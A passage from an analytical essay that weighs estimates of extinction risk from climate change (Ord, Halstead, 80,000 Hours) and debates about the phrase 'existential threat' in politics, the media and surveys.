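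The point about ranking is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether 1 in 100,000 is too low, because if cascades make every danger worse, they make climate change worse too. The argument from survival is stronger, but Futerman reasonably replied that the world economy has been this tightly connected for only a few decades. If the chance of a global cascade were 5 percent per century, the chance of seeing one within forty years would be only about 2 percent, so the fact that none has happened is almost no evidence against a risk of that size. Halstead countered that deaths from weather disasters have fallen enormously over the past century, which suggests that societies are becoming more resilient. That decline is good evidence about ordinary disasters but weaker evidence about unprecedented ones.

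When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to total existential risk, but expressed little confidence in such figures. The top of that range is 20 times Ord's estimate and 2,000 times Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, while the bottom is below Ord's estimate. Of all the objections, this one could raise the estimates most, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much.

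### Atlantic currents and the food supply

Halstead suspected that climate models understate the chance that the Atlantic currents will collapse, and later research has not settled the matter. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that, if emissions continued at their current pace, a collapse would most likely come around the middle of this century. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the currents weakened but did not collapse completely in any of them.

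Suppose that all of Halstead's indirect risk came from a collapse of these currents, and that he gave the collapse a 1 percent chance. If the collapse were instead certain, his best guess would rise a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is his rough upper limit. To argue for a higher estimate, a critic would have to show that the consequences of a collapse are worse than he thinks.

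Food is central to most of the proposed cascades. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10 percent of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. Halstead still expects average food supplies to grow. His critics answer that averages are irrelevant, because a sudden shortage in several regions at once could cause unrest and export bans even in a decade when harvests were generally growing.

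Existing projections of deaths are far below the thresholds in *Climate Endgame*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, collected several in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). One model projects 9 million excess deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 2.4°C, 83 million if it reaches 4.1°C, and nearly 300 million in its most extreme scenario. Even 300 million is less than 4 percent of the people alive today. But studies of deaths seldom cover the most extreme possibilities. Of 2,143 papers on health and climate change in a review that Kemp and colleagues cite, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

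In 2023, Catherine Richards and colleagues estimated a much larger toll of about 6 billion deaths from starvation with 8–12°C of warming. The main objection to their estimate is that it holds cropland fixed, so farmers cannot move to land that warming has made usable. That probably makes the estimate too high, although new land further north might have poor soil and would take time to develop.

Even if the figure is right, it has little effect on Halstead's estimate of the direct risk, which already assumes that warming of about 10°C would kill everyone. The study matters more to the argument about definitions, since 6 billion deaths would be a global catastrophe by any standard but leave survivors who might rebuild.

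### Unknown unknowns

80,000 Hours, in its profile *Climate change*, estimates that climate change is hundreds of times less likely than catastrophic pandemics to cause extinction directly. Even with indirect effects included, it rates climate change as more than ten times less likely to cause extinction than either pandemics or nuclear war. An early version of the profile put the direct risk of extinction at about 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at about 1 in 1,000. The organisation later cut the direct estimate to less than 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect one to about 1 in 10,000.

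The later figures from 80,000 Hours imply that Ord's 1 in 1,000 is too high by a factor of about ten. The comparison is rough, because Ord's figure also covers collapses that humanity survives but never recovers from. 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its list of most pressing problems in 2024. Its main reasons were that warming above 4°C had become less likely and that the world was already spending more than $1 trillion a year on the problem.

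Part of the case for the low figures was that unknown effects should roughly cancel out, with some making matters worse than expected and others better. The profile based this on the IPCC's work on climate sensitivity, which combines physics, modern measurements and evidence from past climates. A reader objected that the IPCC had said only that these lines of evidence were unlikely to all be biased in the same direction, which is a reason to trust the estimate of sensitivity. It had not said that scientists could foresee how crops, governments or armies would respond to the heat. This objection seems right, because physics limits how hot the planet can get but does not put a comparable limit on how badly people might react.

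Other critics questioned the step from direct to indirect risk. The early version assumed that the indirect risk was at most ten times the direct risk, and the later one assumed a few orders of magnitude. Neither gave much reason for its ratio. A danger could have almost no chance of killing everyone by itself and still make a nuclear war noticeably more likely.

Very small estimates are especially sensitive to mistakes of this kind. Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

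0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. That is eleven times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Halstead's figure of 1 in 5 million for a moist or runaway greenhouse is open to the same correction. Ord's estimate is much less so, partly because it is larger to begin with and partly because he says outright that there may be mechanisms nobody has thought of.

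Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more general version of the argument. A global catastrophe is any event whose severity passes some threshold, so the less certain people are about the severity, the more probability usually lies beyond the threshold. For example, take a best guess that 3 percent of the population will die, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the chance of losing more than 25 percent is about 1 in 185,000. If it is 10 points, the chance is about 1 in 70. (These inputs are invented, and a bell curve is a crude choice for deaths, which cannot be negative.)

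Seth Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until someone shows otherwise. He does not estimate how large the risk is, and he points out that two dangers can both deserve the label while differing enormously in size. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Ord's estimate to Halstead's, or the reverse.

### Is the question itself mistaken?

Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think people should stop asking whether climate change is an existential risk and ask how much it adds to the total risk of extinction, or of the collapse of industrial society, in a particular scenario. Risk is a matter of probability, so a yes or no leaves out the most important part of the answer. Climate change also consists of many different effects that interact with other dangers, and in their view the term "existential risk" is too vague to settle the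 matter. The scenario matters because warming of 3°C might be manageable in a world of trust and close cooperation, but catastrophic in one full of conflict, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Kemp also accuses Ord of setting out to judge whether people would survive extreme warming, then answering the easier question of whether they could. If parts of the Earth stay habitable, that shows only that survival is possible. Baum adds that after 20°C of warming the cooler places might have poor soil or unsuitable weather for farming. He also thinks that asking whether people could survive is too strict a test, because nuclear winter would fail it too. With indoor heating and stored food, people could in principle live through even a 35°C drop in temperature.

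This criticism is sound, but correcting the reasoning at 20°C would hardly change the estimates, since warming that extreme is so unlikely. The distinction between "could" and "would" matters much more at 3 or 4°C, where the danger comes from what people do to one another.

Beard and Kemp's complaint about yes-or-no answers does not really apply to Ord, who gave a probability. His way of measuring a risk factor is very close to the question they recommend, though he never used it to estimate the risk from climate change. Asking their question leaves the danger the same size but shifts attention from the direct risk, where the physics is fairly well understood, to the indirect risk, where Halstead's best guess and the top of Futerman's range are far apart.

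Answers to the new question are also easy to misread, because the contributions of different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. In Kemp's story of 2075, humanity would have survived if either the warming or the nuclear war had not happened. Each therefore contributes the whole of that risk, and together they contribute 200 percent. A large contribution from climate change would not imply a small one from nuclear weapons, and people could prevent the same catastrophe by working on either.

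## Defences of the popular usage and the confusion it causes

Climate change could be an existential threat in the popular sense even if all the low estimates are correct. Ord and Halstead estimated the danger to humanity as a whole, whereas an island government that uses the phrase is usually talking about its own country. Defenders of the popular usage begin their argument with this difference, and critics reply that many listeners don't notice it.

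### Existential for whom?

Huggel and colleagues proposed a definition that would make the popular usage precise. They call a risk existential if it threatens the existence of a particular subject, which can be one person, a community, a state or all of humanity. They distinguish three levels of harm. Threats to survival count as existential, as do threats to basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter. A loss of well-being normally doesn't, but it can if a state becomes unable to offer its people an acceptable life and its own survival comes into doubt.

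On this definition, the 2021 floods in western Europe were existential for many people and for some small communities in Germany, but not for Germany as a whole. A group can also cease to exist while its members survive. Some Indigenous people in the Andes, for example, have told researchers that their community would no longer exist if the glaciers disappeared.

Speakers who adopt the definition therefore have to say whose existence is at stake. Huggel and colleagues also want researchers to specify how the threat works, which systems it would damage, how large and probable it is, and how fast it would arrive.

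The definition fits how the IPCC used the word in 2022, when it wrote about threatened islands, relocation and what UN negotiators call "loss and damage". None of the "key risks" in the panel's reports is severe enough to threaten human civilisation. Huggel and colleagues suggest that the public often says "existential" where the IPCC would say "high" or "very high".

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, defends a similar usage. He argues that climate change could wipe out many cultures, traditions and languages even if humanity limits warming and adapts to the rest. One of his examples is the Inuit, whose way of life is under threat as the Arctic ice declines.

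Reserving the word for threats to the whole species also raises a moral objection. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, uses "existential risk" to mean a threat of human extinction, but has reservations about the term. Many Indigenous groups have already lived through mass death, the loss of their land and the destruction of their culture. They have good reason to resent a usage in which such losses count as "existential" only when they happen to everyone.

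The broader definition is weak because it covers so much. If an existential risk can be a risk to one person, malaria is an existential risk to a child who catches it. Huggel and colleagues suggest that a risk to a few individuals might count as a low level of existential risk and a risk to a state as a high one, but they don't develop the idea. Their definition justifies calling climate change an existential threat, but not the only one or the worst, because poverty and disease qualify just as easily.

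### Five experts, several meanings

In Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* (2025), three of five experts answered yes, for quite different reasons.

The climate scientist Michael Mann said there was no question that climate change is an existential threat, but he meant a threat to civilisation. He thought extinction very unlikely except in the most severe scenarios, but found it "easy to envision" a collapse of civilisation. In 2019 he had similarly written to FactCheck.org that the idea of humans going extinct from climate change "simply cannot be defended scientifically".

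The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò also called climate change an existential threat, but said the danger comes mainly from how political systems respond to floods, fires and droughts. He argued that governments turn natural hazards into social disasters when they protect private interests instead of the public.

The psychologist Renée Lertzman used "existential" in a third sense. In her view, climate change is existential because it makes people ask what a good life is and whether they can imagine a future. This sense is closer to Sartre's than to Ord's, and no estimate of extinction risk could count against her claim.

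Kennedy Mbeva, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reserved the strict sense of the term for threats to humanity but said that rising seas could be existential for some island states.

Mann and Táíwò come closest to contradicting the low estimates. A permanent collapse would also be existential in Ord's sense, but neither gave a probability or said whether survivors would rebuild, so their answers are hard to compare with Halstead's figures.

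Baum, the fifth member of the panel, objected that the technical definition covers futures in which humanity still exists, a complaint Greaves partly concedes. He called this usage "an abuse of the phrase" and prefers "global catastrophic risk". This is a fair point against anyone who corrects politicians by appealing to the literal meaning of "existential", because the technical definition also departs from that meaning, though in a different direction.

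### What the word could justify

Some activists use the threat of extinction to justify their tactics. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, wrote in 2019 that humanity's survival depended largely on revolutionary changes in the next decade. McLaughlin asks what actions a threat on that scale would justify.

Philosophers of climate justice have mostly ignored extinction, and McLaughlin thinks this is because their standards would be violated long before extinction became possible. Even the least demanding of the main accounts requires that warming not set back efforts to reduce global poverty. But governments have already failed to meet these standards, so philosophers also have to ask how people may resist.

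The writer Andreas Malm argues that the climate movement should sabotage fossil fuel infrastructure. He says property rights must be balanced against a weight that "must tend towards the infinite", because the climate threat encompasses every other value. His position goes further than a common liberal view, which holds that protesters who break the law should do so openly and peacefully and accept the punishment.

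McLaughlin replies that disruptive protest may not need such a dramatic defence. Even John Rawls, whose theory of civil disobedience is supposed to be especially strict, required civility only in nearly just societies, and countries with large emissions probably don't qualify. Serious injustice alone could justify some uncivil protest. The threat of extinction would mainly affect how far protesters could go. McLaughlin leaves that question open but warns that the appeal to extinction "can look like a blank cheque".

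That worry seems right. If the stakes were infinite, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would justify as much as a 1 in 10 chance, and the same argument would justify sabotage against anything with a tiny chance of ending humanity. So far, the radicals have been far more restrained than their rhetoric. Most rule out violence against people, and one of Malm's central examples is letting the air out of SUV tyres, provided the owners are told.

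### Why some scientists avoid the phrase

Swain's objection, as he explained it to Grist, was partly about physics. Many people believe that past a certain point warming will sustain itself indefinitely, but climate scientists know of no such threshold for the planet as a whole. Individual parts of the system, such as ice sheets and coral reefs, may have thresholds beyond which they cannot recover.

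Swain also worried about the effect on young people, some of whom had called or emailed him because they believed they would soon die from climate change. Jacquelyn Gill, a climate scientist at the University of Maine, told Grist that anxiety was "immobilizing people to the point of just giving up". She wants people to think of climate change as a dimmer switch, where every bit of action helps, instead of an on-off switch between doomed and safe. Neither scientist knew how common these reactions were, and according to Grist, the students who wrote to Swain were probably a small minority.

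Adam Schlosser, deputy director of a climate research programme at MIT, put the chance of human extinction from climate change at "very low, if not zero" in MIT Climate Portal's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023). He ranked climate change well below nuclear war and pandemics as a risk to humanity, but called it an existential threat to island nations. He understood that people used such language more widely to get attention, but he found it "a little distorted" and said it would be a tragedy if nobody acted unless human existence was at stake. The climate scientist Kate Marvel makes the same argument: "It shouldn't take an apocalypse to make us do the right thing."

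Some critics go further and accuse politicians of hyperbole. That charge is easier to prove against "uninhabitable" than against "existential threat". In a January 2020 debate, Sanders warned that, without American leadership, "the planet we are leaving our kids will be uninhabitable". Swain said, in UCLA's *Daniel Swain Quoted in KCRA Sacramento*, that no plausible climate scenario would make the Earth truly uninhabitable. The claim that the whole planet will be uninhabitable is false, but "existential threat" does not specify what is threatened, so it can mislead without being false.

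### When Biden ranked warming above nuclear war

A speaker can make that defence unavailable by adding a comparison, as Biden did in Hanoi when he called warming the "only" existential threat to humanity. Bloomberg took him literally, opening its report in The Star by saying he had called climate change the sole threat to humanity's existence. Later in September 2023 he told the United Nations that his team had treated climate change as an existential threat "not only for us, but for all of humanity", according to E&E News' *Biden warns 'what awaits us' without climate action*.

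The UN version is vague enough to defend, but the Hanoi version is a claim about relative risk that the technical literature does not support. Ord gives nuclear war the same 1 in 1,000 probability as climate change, and both Schlosser and 80,000 Hours consider nuclear war the greater danger to humanity's survival. The popular sense doesn't support the claim either. If threats to countries count as existential, warming is not the only one, because a nuclear war could destroy whole countries.

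The longer wording in Informed Comment makes the literal reading even less plausible, because it ties the threat to passing 1.5°C, and neither Ord nor Halstead sees a serious chance of extinction near that temperature. Perhaps Biden meant that warming is already happening while a nuclear war may never come. That would be a reasonable fear, but it is a different claim from the one he made.

### When "not existential" sounds like "not serious"

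Corrections of the popular usage can cause confusion too. FactCheck.org's correction of Sanders, which drew much ridicule in 2019, was more careful than its critics suggested. The full article, *FactChecking the October Democratic Debate*, acknowledged that politicians' meaning was "not entirely clear" and called the word incorrect only "if taken literally to mean the end of humanity". It then described serious risks to civilisation and quoted a NASA scientist who said that some places could become uninhabitable. But the summary at the top left out that condition, so anyone who read only the summary saw an unqualified contradiction of Sanders.

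FAIR, a group that criticises media coverage, listed "Climate Change Is Not an Existential Threat" as the first myth in the press's treatment of Sanders's 2019 climate plan, and in its headline, it called the journalists responsible "climate minimizers". It cited evidence that even 1.5°C of warming could have catastrophic consequences, such as the melting of Arctic sea ice and the West Antarctic ice cap. This evidence is a good answer to someone who thinks climate change is harmless, but it doesn't address the view of someone who says only that humanity will survive.

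The most prominent case was *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), published in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil. It rejected the "doomsday view" that warming would soon devastate civilisation. Gates wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for the poorest, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He expected 2–3°C of warming by 2100 and argued that poverty and disease would remain bigger problems for most poor people. He added that aid budgets were shrinking and that Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, would have 25 percent less money over the next five years than over the previous five.

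Gates predicted that some people would see the memo as a sneaky way of arguing against taking climate change seriously, so he called climate change "a very important problem" and said that every tenth of a degree mattered. The next day Trump announced that he had won the "War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted being "completely WRONG". Gates called this "a gigantic misreading of the memo" (Axios, *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift*, 2025) and said that his funding for both climate and health was rising. At the same event he told the audience, "I'm a climate activist, but I'm also a child survival activist" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

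Trump's reading requires two false steps, from "humanity will survive" to "the harm is small", and from there to "the problem was invented". The memo explicitly denies the first step and doesn't support the second. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, in *Climate Gates*, blamed Gates anyway, because the reaction was "entirely predictable". In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the economist Gernot Wagner compared the memo to a Rorschach test because anyone could quote the parts they liked. The geographer Mike Hulme (2025), in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, also rejects the first step, describing human-caused climate change as a real risk, but a relative one, and "not existential".

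The episode is weak evidence that careful denials change anyone's mind. Gates said that he had not expected to convert the "non-believers" and that he hadn't. But the episode does show how the popular phrase can cause accurate statements to be misunderstood. Once people have heard for years that climate change threatens humanity's existence, a statement that humanity will survive can sound like a retraction.

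Much of the serious criticism of Gates's memo was about money rather than extinction, and it would have been the same if nobody had ever used the word "existential". Climate scientists accused him of presenting a false choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor. He replied that the people who set foreign aid budgets often do have to choose between climate and health.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

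Fear that climate change will end humanity is common. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that climate change made them think "humanity is doomed".

The survey had no questions about what respondents meant by "doomed" or which messages they had heard, so it can't show that talk of an existential threat caused the belief. McLaughlin notes that the respondents' distress was also linked to a sense that governments had failed and betrayed them. Their anger and fear had generally not turned into complete despair, which is some evidence against the idea that such beliefs paralyse people.

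Polls about human extinction give lower numbers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34 percent and a pandemic by 26 percent. In 2023, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), the figures were 55 percent for nuclear war, 38 percent for climate change and about 17 percent for AI or robots. The public ranked climate change above AI, whereas Ord considers AI a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

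The 34 percent who picked climate change as one of the three most likely causes of extinction do not all expect it to kill everyone, because even someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can answer that question. The wording of the question also affects the result. When YouGov asked Americans in another 2023 poll how concerned they were about various causes of extinction, 52 percent expressed concern about climate change.

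In YouGov polls, the share of Britons who put nuclear war among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 43 to 61 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the share who chose climate change barely changed, from 42 to 41 percent. Most Britons and Americans do not choose climate change, despite years of hearing politicians call it an existential threat. A third or more do, which is still a large group if most scientists think the risk is tiny.

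Experiments are better suited to testing the effects of wording, because researchers can assign it at random. In 2021 Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart compared news about "climate change" with news about a "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The stronger terms had little effect on readers' engagement with the issue, and "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible.

In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that used bleak information to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. But none of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

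Neither experiment isolated the effect of the phrase "existential threat". The claim that it paralyses people rests mostly on anecdotes like Swain's and Gill's, and the claim that it spurs them to act has no better support. Researchers could test both claims by describing climate change to one group as "an existential threat", to a second as "an existential threat to island nations" and to a third as "a very serious threat", then asking people in each group what they expected to happen and what they were willing to do.
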